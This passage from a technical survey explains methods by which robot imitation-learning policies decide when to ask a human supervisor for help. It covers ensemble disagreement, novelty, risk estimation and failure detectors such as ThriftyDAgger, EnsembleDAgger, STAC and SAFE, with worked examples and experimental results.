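The two low scores in the last row are doubtful because ordinary accuracy has to lie between a rule's accuracy on failed runs and its accuracy on successful runs, and both reported scores fall outside that range. Lee and colleagues also gave all three methods the same percentile and patience settings, which may not have suited ThriftyDAgger and EnsembleDAgger. Still, Diff-DAgger leads clearly on every task. In one plugging attempt, it asked for help as soon as the charger slipped, 9.1 seconds in. ThriftyDAgger asked at 14.7 seconds, after the robot had dropped the charger, and EnsembleDAgger never asked.

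Better requests for help also led to better policies. With the same number of demonstrations, the image-based plugging policy succeeded 84% of the time with Diff-DAgger, 47% with ThriftyDAgger, 37% with EnsembleDAgger and 49% with plain imitation. On a real robot loading bread into a toaster, Diff-DAgger succeeded in 95% of 20 trials and plain imitation in 80%. Diff-DAgger also trains one policy where EnsembleDAgger trains five, and each update on the pushing task took 0.54 hours, 7.8 times faster than with EnsembleDAgger.

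### Learning from when people take over

People who watch a robot already decide when to step in, and those decisions can train a rule for requesting help. In *HG-DAgger*, by Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, a human driver takes over whenever the car seems to be in danger and keeps control until the car is safe. At each takeover, the system records the policy's "doubt", which is how much several networks disagree about the action. The doubt threshold is the average of the last quarter of these records, when the policy was closest to its final form.

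Kelly and colleagues checked the threshold by starting a simulated car in similar situations with doubt above or below it. Above the threshold, the car had 12 times as many collisions per metre and left the road 20 times as often. They didn't use the threshold to request takeovers, though they suggested it for future work.

HG-DAgger's policy trains only on what the driver does after taking over. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, point out that the driver also provides information by leaving the car alone. Their method learns a cost for each action in each state from three kinds of evidence:

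- Actions that the driver allowed should cost no more than a fixed limit.
- The last 15 actions before a takeover should cost more than the limit.
- The driver's own action after a takeover should cost less than any alternative.

The policy picks the action with the lowest cost. If even that action's cost is over the limit, the driver would probably step in, so the cost could also trigger a request for help, although Spencer and colleagues didn't use it that way. On a physical one-tenth-scale car, the method needed 311 steps of human control to learn to take a corner without collisions. HG-DAgger needed only 223 but learned a jerkier policy, probably because it had learned mostly from emergency corrections.

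Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) turn this idea into a request rule, the Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*. They start with two runs in which the supervisor decides when to take over, then train a score Q(s, a) on the supervisor's data. In each state, the target is −1 for the supervisor's action and +1 for the policy's current action if it differs from the supervisor's by more than a tolerance.

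A second training loss pulls each score towards 0.99 times the highest score available in the next state. With this loss alone, a score of 1 would lead to a score of about 0.67 forty steps earlier, so the score can rise before the policy makes its mistake. The system asks for help when the score is above the 95th percentile of scores in states the policy has visited, and it keeps updating this threshold.

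Cai and colleagues argue that a fixed uncertainty threshold can't adapt to an improving policy. In one of their driving examples, the car ahead suddenly turned, but the uncertainty score was too low to trigger a request. Later, the policy could handle a bend safely, but the score was still high enough to trigger one. AIM recalculates its targets as the policy changes, so a state's target is no longer +1 once the policy agrees with the supervisor there. On a simple road with traffic cones and a roadblock, AIM asked only near the obstacles after 2,000 training steps and not at all after 4,000. ThriftyDAgger was still asking near both obstacles after 4,000.

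In the main driving test, with 2,000 steps of supervision, AIM's policies succeeded 82% of the time, close to the supervisor's 84%. EnsembleDAgger reached 60% and ThriftyDAgger 58%. In a grid of rooms with doors, AIM reached 63% with about 400 supervisor steps, while ThriftyDAgger reached 42% with 2,000.

These results don't show that fixed thresholds were to blame. ThriftyDAgger updated its thresholds regularly in these experiments and did no better than EnsembleDAgger, whose threshold was fixed. AIM's percentile threshold also falls when all its scores fall, so lower scores alone can't reduce requests. Looking ahead seems to matter more, because without the second loss, AIM's success rate in the driving test dropped from 82% to 57%, about the same as its rivals'. In this test, predicting present disagreement was apparently no better than measuring uncertainty.

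The supervisor in these experiments was a trained network that took over when its action differed enough from the policy's. AIM therefore learned to copy that rule, but people may follow a different one. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot and tended to step in when its progress stalled. Their actions were better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, so a large difference from the human's action is weak evidence that the robot is wrong.

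People may also step in later than they should. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) compares policies trained on corrections made after an error with policies trained on corrections made before one. Over 120 successful runs each, the first group made 214 unnecessary recovery movements and the second made 21. A request rule trained on late takeovers would probably trigger requests too late as well.

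### Can a model predict the policy's errors?

The main objection to predicting discrepancy is that a predictor trained on the policy's data may be wrong in the same places as the policy. SafeDAgger's classifier takes as input the last convolutional layer of the policy network, which is the policy's summary of the camera image, rather than the image itself. If a clear road and a road with a pale barrier across it produce the same summary, the policy will steer the same way in both cases, and the classifier will rate both the same.

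Zhang and Cho expect the classifier to do better than the policy because it has extra data and an easier task. It might only need to tell a busy road from an empty one, while the policy has to choose a steering angle. But the extra data comes from laps the supervisor drove, so it contains few of the states that the policy drifts into. The fabric experiment suggests that this is a real problem. Both of LazyDAgger's failures and three of SafeDAgger's occurred because the system didn't ask for help when the true discrepancy was high.

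In *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) work out when one model can predict another's loss. They consider a model that gives a probability p for a yes-or-no outcome. If p is correct, the model's expected squared error is p(1 − p), so p already provides an estimate of the model's loss. A separate loss predictor is useful only if it improves on this estimate.

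Suppose a model gives a 90% chance that the supervisor will brake in a certain kind of scene, which implies an expected loss of 0.09. Half of these scenes have wet roads, where the supervisor always brakes, and half have dry roads, where the supervisor brakes 80% of the time. The true expected loss is 0.01 on wet roads and 0.17 on dry ones. The model's self-estimate is right on average but wrong in both cases, and a loss predictor given the road surface could do better. With the same information, however, the original model could learn to predict 100% on wet roads and 80% on dry ones. Its self-estimates would then be correct, and the loss predictor could not improve on them.

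The original model in this example is calibrated, because the supervisor brakes in 90% of the scenes where it predicts 90%. It isn't multicalibrated, which would require its probabilities to be right within subgroups too. The general result is

½A ≤ M ≤ √A′

Here A is the most that any loss predictor in a given class can reduce the squared error of the self-estimate, and A′ is the same quantity for a slightly larger class. M is the largest calibration error that can be found with a set of tests built from the predictors in the first class. If M is close to zero, no loss predictor in that class can help much, while a large M means that some predictor in the larger class can help. In experiments on credit and bank marketing data, Gollakota and colleagues found that loss predictors gained almost nothing over models that were already well calibrated. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective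 Classifier?* (2025) applies the result to cases where each answer is either right or wrong, as when a policy picks from a short list of actions.

If a classifier that reads the policy's own features predicts the policy's errors much better than the policy's self-estimate does, this suggests that the policy could have used those features better. A predictor with extra information can help more. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses an X-ray model trained elsewhere but also has the patient's medical history. Similarly, a robot's error predictor might use a force sensor that the policy lacks.

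The result doesn't rule out SafeDAgger, whose policy outputs a single steering angle with no probability attached. Because the policy gives no estimate of its own reliability, even a modest predictor adds information. But the theory also assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the training cases, and covariate shift breaks that assumption. In unfamiliar states, the theory guarantees nothing about the predictor or a policy's self-estimate. The same objection applies to Diff-DAgger, because the network that chooses an action also scores it.

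### When the size of the error is misleading

Even a perfect prediction of the discrepancy may not identify the risky states, as in the example of the gripper in open air. SafeDAgger's threshold treats a steering error of 0.05 the same on an empty straight road as beside another car. Spencer and colleagues note that cutting across the tip of a corner barely changes the measurements their car uses to score actions, but causes a crash.

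Discrepancy can rank errors in the wrong order. Suppose a driver could pass an obstacle by steering 0.3 to the left or 0.3 to the right, and chooses left. A policy that steers right passes safely but has a deviation of 0.6², or 0.36. A policy that averages the two drives straight into the obstacle, but its deviation is only 0.3², or 0.09. Both deviations are far above SafeDAgger's threshold, so the system would ask for help either way. But a threshold between 0.09 and 0.36 would cause a false alarm for the safe policy and miss the crash.

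DAgger's guarantee accounts for how much a single wrong action can worsen the outcome, through the quantity u, but a discrepancy rule doesn't reflect how this effect varies between states. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) similarly criticises driving systems that hand over control when the policy and the supervisor disagree, because disagreement doesn't mean that a correction is necessary or still possible. Its own rule simulates what the car could do next, and is meant to hand over control when ordinary emergency braking would no longer prevent a collision but another manoeuvre still could.

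## Asking where several models disagree

Predicting action discrepancy means estimating what the supervisor would do. Another approach is to train several models on the same demonstrations and compare their actions, on the assumption that the models will disagree where data is lacking. If five policies all steer left, the demonstrations are probably enough to determine the action. If two steer left and three steer right, the system should ask the supervisor.

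### Uncertainty sampling and query by committee

The idea comes from active learning, in which a program chooses which examples a person should label. The simplest version, uncertainty sampling, picks the examples that the current classifier is least sure about, usually those closest to its dividing line. *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* describes such a method, which works with any classifier that outputs a class and a measure of certainty. That measure has to be meaningful even when the classifier has been trained on very few examples, which is difficult. Without a good first classifier, the program may sample almost at random for a long time before it finds an example of a rare class.

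*Query by committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) proposed training several models on the same data and asking for a label where they disagree most. One of its test problems was a high-low game, in which the learner locates a hidden number from examples labelled "above" or "below". Suppose the labels so far place the number between 0.3 and 0.7, and four models guess 0.35, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65. All four agree about examples at 0.2 and 0.9, so labels there would add nothing. They split evenly at 0.5, and a label there would halve the range. Five labels that each halved the range would shrink its width from 0.4 to 0.0125.

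In the two simple problems that Seung and colleagues studied, the error fell exponentially with the number of requests. Freund, Seung and colleagues proved a similar result in *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* (1992) for two models that filter a random stream of examples, provided that requests keep yielding some minimum amount of information. A robot also has to judge states one at a time as they arrive, but its states aren't a random stream, because they depend on what the policy has just done.

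### Confidence-based autonomy

Chernova and Veloso (2009), in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, built an early request rule for robots on the confidence of a single classifier. They distinguish unfamiliar states, which lie far from every demonstration, from ambiguous ones, where the supervisor chose different actions in similar-looking states. The agent acts alone only if the current state passes two tests:

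- Its distance to the nearest training state is less than three times the average distance between nearest neighbours in the training data.
- The classifier's confidence is above a threshold, which is the average confidence of its mistakes on held-out examples. Each decision boundary has its own threshold.

The distance test guards against the problem Laskey describes, where a classifier is highly confident far from any data. For example, if the training states form a ring, many classifiers are most confident in the empty middle.

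Chernova and Veloso tested the method on a simulated motorway. The car drove at a fixed 60 mph among slower traffic and could only stay in its lane or move one lane left or right. Every method began with the same 300 demonstrations. The collision rate is the share of time steps in which the trained car was touching another car.

| Who chose the demonstrations | Demonstrations | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
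| Supervisor, anticipating what would help | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| Agent, with one hand-picked confidence threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| Agent, with a threshold for each boundary | 504 | 1.9% |
| Supervisor, correcting mistakes afterwards | 547 | 0% |
| Agent (a threshold for each boundary) and supervisor corrections | 703 | 0% |

With separate thresholds, the agent needed fewer than half as many demonstrations as the supervisor had chosen, but it stopped asking while it was still hitting other cars, typically by merging too close to them. Only corrections removed these last collisions, which suggests that the classifier was confident and wrong. But with corrections alone, the supervisor had to watch constantly, and the car had 278 collisions during training, compared with 188 for the combined method. One of the two researchers supplied all the demonstrations, so other supervisors might get different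 results.

Like SHIV, the method can keep requesting labels for the same states when the supervisor labels them inconsistently, because more labels don't raise the classifier's confidence. Chernova and Veloso later extended the method so that the policy could explicitly represent a choice between actions in such states.

### How an ensemble measures doubt

An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately for the same task, usually from different random starting weights. For K networks, the variance in state s is

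v(s) = (1/K) Σ ‖aₖ(s) − ā(s)‖²

where aₖ(s) is the action of network k and ā(s) is the average action. Training pushes all the networks towards the supervisor's action at the training states. Elsewhere nothing forces them to agree, so their differences can grow.

Suppose a car's state x is its distance to the right of the lane's centre, and the demonstrations include states 0, 1 and 2, with steering angles of 0, −0.1 and −0.2, where negative angles steer left. Model A fits these with the straight line −0.1x. Model B adds 0.05x(x − 1)(x − 2) to that line, and model C subtracts it. This term is zero at all three training states, so all three models fit the data equally well.

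| State | Model A | Model B | Model C | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.100 | −0.100 | −0.100 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.150 | −0.169 | −0.131 | 0.0002 |
| 2.5 | −0.250 | −0.156 | −0.344 | 0.0059 |
| 3 | −0.300 | 0.000 | −0.600 | 0.0600 |

With a threshold of 0.001, the system would let the policy act at 1.5 and would ask for help at 2.5 and 3. But if all three models had been straight lines, they would have agreed at 3 as well, and the system wouldn't have asked. Networks of the same design can also agree far from the data.

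Ensembles can also miss ambiguity. If the supervisor sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, networks trained to minimise squared error may all learn the average of the two actions, and the variance between them would be close to zero. A classifier that chooses between "left" and "right" would have low confidence there, so a policy using confidence-based autonomy would ask for help too often, while one using an ensemble might not ask at all.

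### Monte Carlo dropout

Training and running several networks takes time and memory, but Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar spread of actions from one. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. It normally stops when training ends, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, so repeated runs on the same state use different parts of the network and give slightly different actions.

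*DropoutDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2017) uses these samples to decide whether the policy or the supervisor should act during training. If at least a fraction p of the policy's sampled actions lie within a distance τ of the supervisor's action, the system carries out the average of the samples. Otherwise it carries out the supervisor's action. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, τ was 0.3 and p was 0.6.

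With DropoutDAgger, the policy learned about as fast as with other versions of DAgger, and this was the only version in which letting the policy act did not lower the reward during training. In a second test, a simulated car had to find its way out of a room using very noisy distance readings, and DropoutDAgger again trained a good policy without compromising safety. In both tests, the rule used the supervisor's action at every step, so it reduced how often the supervisor took control but not how often the supervisor had to supply an action.

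The training saved by using dropout instead of an ensemble can be small. In a later test, Menda and colleagues fitted a wavy curve to eight points with several methods. The simplest ensemble trained ten networks for 300 passes through the data each, or 3,000 in total, compared with 2,400 for the single dropout network. They also compared the methods with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from the data. Judged by eye, ensembles matched it better than dropout did.

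### EnsembleDAgger

Because of that comparison, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) replaced dropout with an ensemble in *EnsembleDAgger*. They also wanted to fix a weakness in SafeDAgger, whose single discrepancy threshold does not depend on how close the robot is to danger.

The ideal threshold would tighten as the robot approached danger, but the location of the danger may be unknown. Menda and colleagues assume that supervisors prefer to keep away from failure. If so, states near failure rarely appear in the demonstrations, and an unfamiliar state is more likely to be near failure. Ensemble variance, which they call doubt, should be high in unfamiliar states, so it can stand in for closeness to danger. The policy should therefore depart less from the supervisor's action as doubt increases.

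A rule could express this as a smooth curve, but someone would have to choose its shape. EnsembleDAgger uses two fixed limits instead:

- Under the doubt rule, the variance of the networks' actions must be no more than χ.
- Under the discrepancy rule, the squared distance between the networks' average action and the supervisor's action must be no more than τ.

The policy acts only if both conditions hold. In the steering example, let the variance limit χ be 0.001 and the squared-distance limit τ be 0.1. At state 2.5 the variance is 0.0059, so the supervisor takes over, even if the supervisor would also have steered at the average angle of −0.25. At state 1.5 the variance is below χ. But if the supervisor swerves at −0.65 to avoid a cyclist, the squared distance from the policy's −0.15 is 0.25, which exceeds τ, so the supervisor still takes over.

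The combined rule needs the supervisor's action at every step, either to carry it out or to compare it with the policy's. This wasn't a problem for Menda and colleagues, who weren't trying to reduce requests within a run. The doubt rule alone needs the supervisor's action only when it triggers a request, so it can be used in deployment.

#### The pendulum

The first experiment used a simulated pendulum, which the policy had to steer to its rest position. Its state is just an angle and a speed, so Menda and colleagues could draw a map of where each rule let the policy act. A formula served as the supervisor, and the policy was an ensemble of ten networks. To compare the two rules fairly, they adjusted χ and τ before each round so both rules gave the policy control over equally large areas of the map.

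Under the doubt rule, the area where the policy had control clustered around states that the supervisor had already labelled. The pendulum moved to the edge of this familiar region, where the supervisor took over and supplied useful new examples. Under the discrepancy rule, the area was scattered. The networks' output sometimes matched the supervisor's by chance where they had no data, and the rule then gave the policy control, often in dangerous states. In familiar regions the discrepancy rule was sometimes too strict, so the pendulum rarely left the supervisor's usual paths. After the first three rounds, the policy trained under the doubt rule could bring the pendulum to rest from many more starting states than the one trained under the discrepancy rule.

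Adjusting the thresholds like this is impractical for a real robot, so Menda and colleagues repeated the experiment 30 times with fixed ones. The doubt rule, with χ at 0.001, led to no failures in six rounds of training. The discrepancy rule led to some failures with τ at either 0.1 or 0.05, and the stricter setting reduced them but slowed learning. Both settings gave the policy control over a much larger area than the doubt rule did, which could explain the failures. The larger area doesn't explain why the policy also learned more slowly, so the doubt rule probably did choose better states.

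#### HalfCheetah

The second experiment used HalfCheetah, where the policy receives 18 numbers and outputs six. The ensemble had five networks and trained for seven rounds, adding one run of up to 100 steps each round. Menda and colleagues tried five thresholds for each rule and repeated every setting 100 times. They measured how well the policy ran alone and how well it ran with the supervisor during training. For the same loss of reward during training, the doubt rule produced better policies than the discrepancy rule.

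Adding the discrepancy rule to the doubt rule always raised the reward during training, because the supervisor acted more often. It slightly improved the learned policy when τ was 0.5 and χ was 0.05, but not at every setting. Reward is an imperfect measure of safety, and the task has no strict definition of failure. The results are stronger evidence for using doubt instead of discrepancy than for combining the two.

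Disagreement among the models indicates danger only if the supervisor avoids dangerous states. Menda and colleagues note that this assumption can fail at bottlenecks, where the supervisor has to pass close to danger to finish the task. At a crowded shelf, for example, a robot's networks may agree and the robot may still knock something over. This may be one reason EnsembleDAgger did little better than chance on most of the manipulation tasks in the Diff-DAgger comparison. In Laskey's driving test, too, a committee of models missed more risky states than SHIV did.

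### Sampling many actions from one large policy

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are large robot policies that take images and a written instruction and output movements. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, explain that the older methods suit VLAs badly because training and storing several copies can take too much compute and storage, and Monte Carlo dropout is hard to apply to a model trained without dropout.

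Many of these policies, such as diffusion policies, generate actions from random noise, so running one several times on the same state gives different actions. Measuring the variance of these actions requires no extra training. But Lee and Har argue that this variance mainly reflects aleatoric uncertainty. For example, if a robot could reach around a box from either side, the sampled actions may differ widely even if the policy has learned both routes well.

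*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) found that this kind of variance was a weak warning sign. It flagged six of ten failed runs when a real robot had to push a chair under a table, and only about three in ten failures in a simulated task where two robots closed a box.

Repeated samples may be more useful for choosing an action than for deciding when to ask. In *SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026), the policy samples ten candidate actions, and a second model predicts how far each would be from a demonstrator's action. Carrying out the candidate with the smallest predicted distance raised success on a set of simulated tasks from 56% to 73%. Picking a candidate at random gave 57%, and averaging all ten gave 66%. The gain over averaging therefore came from the predicted distances, not from the amount of disagreement among the candidates.

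### Checking whether successive plans agree

Agia, Sinha and colleagues compare samples drawn at different times instead of measuring their spread at one moment. Their method, STAC (statistical temporal action consistency), uses the fact that many robot policies plan several actions ahead and replan before finishing:

1. The policy samples up to 256 plans for the next 16 steps.
2. The robot carries out the first four or eight steps of one plan, and then the policy samples new plans from the new state.
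3. The system compares the old and new sets over the steps that they both cover. One way to do this is with maximum mean discrepancy, which MMD-IL uses to compare states.
4. It adds the result to a running total for the run and raises a warning when the total passes a threshold.

Suppose half the plans go left around an obstacle and half go right. If the next set of plans has the same split, the score stays low, although the variance is high. If nearly all the plans in one set go left and nearly all in the next go right, the score jumps, which suggests that the earlier plans don't suit the new state.

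*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) explains that the running total can catch a robot that jitters slightly throughout a run, even if no single comparison looks alarming. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the totals from successful runs, which keeps false alarms rare in new runs of the same kind. But the total can only rise, so a slow but successful run might trigger a warning by lasting longer.

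STAC was the only method with a balanced accuracy above 90% on PushT, a simulated pushing task with several good solutions. In the box task, it classified 96% of runs correctly. Some of those runs used boxes of unfamiliar sizes, which the policy still closed 41% of the time. Three novelty scores raised a false alarm in all of these successes, and STAC did so in about 7%. The policy's training loss, which Diff-DAgger uses as its score, was nearly as accurate as STAC in the box task, at 94%, but did worse on PushT. On the real chair task, STAC caught eight of ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successes.

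STAC's main weakness is that it can miss failures when a policy is consistently wrong. A robot that stalls or puts an object in the wrong place may produce nearly the same plan each time. In tests made up mostly of such failures, STAC caught only 44%. Adding a vision-language model that watched video of the robot and judged its progress increased this to 93%, but also raised the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points. Agia notes that the combined system detects failures as they occur and isn't designed to predict them.

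### Perturbing a single network

Lee and Har also look for disagreement between models, as ensembles do, but make the extra models from one trained network. Their method, perturbation-based failure detection (PFD), adds small random changes to some of the network's weights. The changed copies should still produce the same action where the training data firmly determine it, but may disagree where the data don't.

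A large weight matrix holds millions of numbers, so PFD builds each change from two much thinner matrices:

ΔW = (σ/√d) A Bᵀ

A and B are random matrices with 64 columns each, d is the number of inputs to the weight matrix, and σ sets the size of the change. For a weight matrix with 2,048 rows and columns, A and B together hold about 262,000 numbers, one sixteenth as many as a full change would need.

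The system uses the original network and four copies with changed weights, which stay fixed throughout a run. All five start from the same noise, so differences between their actions come only from the weights. The score is the variance of each planned movement across the five networks, averaged over the whole plan and then over the last five plans. The robot always carries out the original network's action.

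Lee and Har tested PFD on 6,000 simulated runs in which they changed the objects' positions, their appearance or the surroundings. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5. PFD averaged 0.866, compared with 0.814 for repeated action sampling, and did better in all 12 sets of tasks. Its balanced accuracy was 76.0%, compared with 71.2% for sampling. Most of the benefit came from the first changed copy, since two networks gave an AUROC of 0.852.

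PFD did worse than a novelty score in a test on a real robot. Lee and Har trained the policy to put a green cup in a box, then tested it with a black cup. It succeeded 30 times and failed 20 times. Random network distillation, the novelty measure in RND-DAgger, scored 0.948, compared with 0.862 for PFD and 0.803 for sampling. Lee and Har suggest that novelty may be more closely tied to failure when a robot has only one simple task.

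PFD needs no extra training, but choosing σ required examples of failure. In simulation, Lee and Har picked 0.6 because it best separated failed runs from successful ones under familiar conditions. On the real robot, with a fine-tuned version of the same model, 0.1 worked best on 20 successes and 10 failures. At 0.3 the AUROC had already dropped to 0.40, worse than guessing, so 0.6 would probably have been useless on the robot.

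## Asking where the task is likely to fail

Novelty and disagreement are only indirect signs of failure. Both can be low at a bottleneck such as the crowded shelf, because every successful demonstration passes through it, but the policy may still not be precise enough to get through. Hoque and colleagues therefore designed ThriftyDAgger to estimate the chance of failure as well.

### How ThriftyDAgger estimates risk

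ThriftyDAgger measures novelty by the variance of an ensemble of five policies, each trained on a different random resample of the supervisor's data.

For risk, another network estimates the chance that the policy will reach the goal if it takes action a in state s and then carries on alone:

Q(s, a) = E[ Σ γ^(t′−t) 1_G(s_t′) ]

The sum starts at the current step t. The term 1_G is 1 in a goal state and 0 elsewhere, and a run ends when it reaches the goal. The discount γ is 0.9999, so a guaranteed success 100 steps away still counts as 0.99, and Q is close to the probability of reaching the goal.

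Nobody has to label states with probabilities. Each recorded step from s to the next state s′ supplies its own training target:

y = 1_G(s) + (1 − 1_G(s)) γ Q(s′, π(s′))

Training then reduces ½(Q(s, a) − y)². The target y is 1 in a goal state. Anywhere else it is the network's current estimate for the next state, very slightly discounted, so information about success spreads backwards from the goal. Suppose a robot has to thread a ring over a cylinder, and jams it half the time. The estimate just above the cylinder should settle near 0.5, and so should the estimates for the states that lead there, even though the ring has not jammed yet.

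The risk of a state is 1 − Q(s, π(s)). The request rule combines it with novelty:

- While the policy is in control, the system asks for a takeover if novelty is above δₕ or risk is above βₕ.
- While the supervisor is in control, the system hands back control only if the squared distance between the two actions is below δᵣ and risk is below βᵣ.

ThriftyDAgger sets these thresholds from data to match a chosen rate of requests. As in LazyDAgger, the condition for handing back control is stricter than the condition for requesting help, so βᵣ is lower than βₕ. For example, with βₕ at 0.4 and βᵣ at 0.1, a jammed ring with a risk of 0.7 would trigger a request even if all five policies agreed. If the risk then fell to 0.2, the supervisor would keep control because the risk would still be above βᵣ.

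The risk network can be wrong in states unlike its training data, so the system asks for help in novel states regardless of the estimated risk. The network also needs training examples in which the policy fails, and the supervisor's demonstrations rarely provide them. In the ring task, the policy therefore made ten extra test runs after every 2,000 training steps to collect such examples. The policy itself still trains only on the supervisor's actions.

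### What novelty and risk each contributed

Hoque and colleagues tested the method with a simulated arm on that ring task, which they call peg insertion. Each interactive method started from the same 30 demonstrations and trained for 10,000 steps, with a person taking over through a keyboard. Plain imitation trained on 45 demonstrations instead and succeeded in 24 of 100 runs. The last two columns of the table below cover all training after the demonstrations.

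| Method | Successes alone (of 100) | Successes with help (of 20) | Takeovers | Human actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 | 20 | 84 | 4,153 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 49 | 12 | 60 | 2,555 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 49 | 18 | 87 | 936 |
| HG-DAgger | 57 | 20 | 124 | 1,705 |
| LazyDAgger | 48 | 11 | 82 | 996 |
| SafeDAgger | 24 | 17 | 334 | 1,540 |

ThriftyDAgger produced the best policy, outperforming even HG-DAgger, in which the person chose when to step in. But it took 43.6 human actions per successful training run, compared with 19.8 for SafeDAgger. By the burden formula, ThriftyDAgger demanded less of the supervisor during training than SafeDAgger only if each handover took longer than about ten actions. LazyDAgger had fewer takeovers and fewer human actions than ThriftyDAgger, so its burden was lower however long each handover took.

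The extra human actions are also extra training data, so better timing may not explain the whole gain. But the extra data can't explain all of it either, because the version without novelty had 50% more human actions than HG-DAgger and still learned a worse policy.

Removing either measure led to 24 fewer successes, which seems to be strong evidence for using both. But when a person could help the finished policy, the version without risk succeeded in 18 of 20 runs and the version without novelty in only 12. On a second task, stacking one block on another, full ThriftyDAgger reached 52 successes out of 100 and HG-DAgger reached 56. ThriftyDAgger fell to 31 without risk and to 8 without novelty, even though the version without novelty received more than twice as many human actions as the version without risk. Estimated risk therefore seems useful alongside novelty but a poor replacement for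 it.

A physical surgical robot had to route a cable around four pegs. ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded in 12 of 15 runs and HG-DAgger's in 10, while plain imitation never succeeded. ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger used about the same number of human actions.

Hoque and colleagues also asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots at once. With the methods that ask for help, participants played a card-matching game until a chime signaled that a robot needed them. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots instead. In 350 steps, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks with ThriftyDAgger, 5.1 with either LazyDAgger or HG-DAgger, and 3.0 with SafeDAgger. Participants found 33.0 pairs of cards with ThriftyDAgger, 20.9 with LazyDAgger, and 17.7 with SafeDAgger. They complained that SafeDAgger kept asking for help in very similar states.

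Extra human effort can't explain this result, because ThriftyDAgger needed the fewest takeovers (7.9) and the fewest human actions (179). The result is better evidence than the training results that ThriftyDAgger times its requests well, although it comes from ten people and one task.

Ablett, Marić and Kelly (2020), in *Fighting Failures with FIRE*, also found that failure prediction and disagreement complement each other. Their system trains a network to tell the expert's actions from the policy's, and stops the robot when its behaviour has looked unlike the expert's for long enough. On three simulated manipulation tasks, this method predicted failure better than an ensemble of ten policies in some cases and worse in others. Asking for help when either method raised an alarm gave reasonable or better results in most cases.

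### Reading failure from a robot policy's internal features

ThriftyDAgger learns a separate risk estimate for each task, which is impractical for a VLA because it may receive an instruction that nobody has tested. *SAFE* (2025) proposes a single failure detector for many tasks. The detector takes the policy's internal features as input. These are the numbers that the network computes just before it produces a movement.

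The idea came from a map of these features for one VLA, π0-FAST, on ten simulated household tasks called LIBERO-10. Features from failing runs gathered in one region, the "failure zone", even when the runs came from different tasks. In one run, the features entered the zone only after the robot dropped a pot.

SAFE trains a small network on recorded runs, each labelled only as a success or a failure. In one version, the network gives each step a value between 0 and 1, and the failure score is the running total. For example, values of 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 give scores of 0.1, 0.2, 1.0 and 1.9. Training raises the totals in failed runs and lowers them in successful ones. The other version uses an LSTM, a network that keeps a memory of earlier steps, and outputs a score between 0 and 1 at each step. Both versions use conformal prediction to set a threshold that changes during a run.

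*SAFE* compares the detectors on four combinations of policy and simulated tasks, with some tasks kept out of training. These are the average AUROCs, where guessing gives 0.5:

| Score | Tasks seen in training | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, running total | 0.814 | 0.780 |
| SAFE, LSTM | 0.823 | 0.770 |
| Distance to past successes and failures | 0.813 | 0.739 |
| Variance of ten sampled actions | 0.713 | 0.708 |
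| Random network distillation | 0.746 | 0.660 |

The method in the third row has no trained detector and only measures whether the current features lie closer to those of earlier failures or earlier successes, yet it does nearly as well as SAFE. Much of SAFE's advantage over action sampling therefore seems to come from using the policy's features and examples of failure. SAFE's detector takes less than a millisecond per check, whereas sampling ten actions made the policies 1.5 to 2.2 times slower.

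On a real arm, the running-total version had the highest AUROC of the methods tested, across 13 tasks with 30 successes and 30 failures each. In simulation, SAFE often raised its alarm early in a failed run, sometimes before a person judged that the robot had failed.

### Finding the moment of failure

SAFE applies a run's label to every step. If a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then misses the bowl, the training data mark the good grasp as a failure too. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, avoid this without asking anyone to label individual steps. Their main training loss compares only the highest score in a failed run with the highest score in a successful one:

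max(0, m − max s_fail + max s_success)

The margin m sets how far apart the two peaks should be. With a margin of 1, peaks of 0.9 and 0.3 give a loss of 0.4. Only the peak counts, so the early steps of the failed run can keep low scores. A second loss takes the step where the score rises most sharply as the start of the failure, and pushes the average score after that step above the average before it.

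Compared with SAFE, this raised balanced accuracy on unseen LIBERO-10 tasks from 77.5% to 83.4% for the policy OpenVLA and from 80.1% to 89.2% for π0. On a real robot, it reached 91.4% on unseen tasks with cubes, compared with 79.7% for SAFE, and 97.2% on unseen kitchen tasks, compared with 87.8%. Its gain over simpler methods can be small. On unseen tasks in another simulated benchmark, it scored 71.3%, compared with 70.4% for a nearest-neighbour distance.

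The estimated start of failure came on average 41.7% of the way through OpenVLA's failed runs, compared with 40.1% in annotations by the language model GPT-5.2. These averages are close, but the two estimates for a single run could differ much more.

### Predicting what a proposed action will lead to

A robot about to knock over a glass may look fine until it moves. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, therefore score the likely result of an action before the robot carries it out. They train two networks:

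1. A detector turns the camera images into a compact summary and gives it a risk score. Its training target is 0 throughout a successful run, and rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a failed run.
2. A predictor takes the current summary and the policy's next few actions, and estimates what the summary will be afterwards. The detector then scores this predicted summary.

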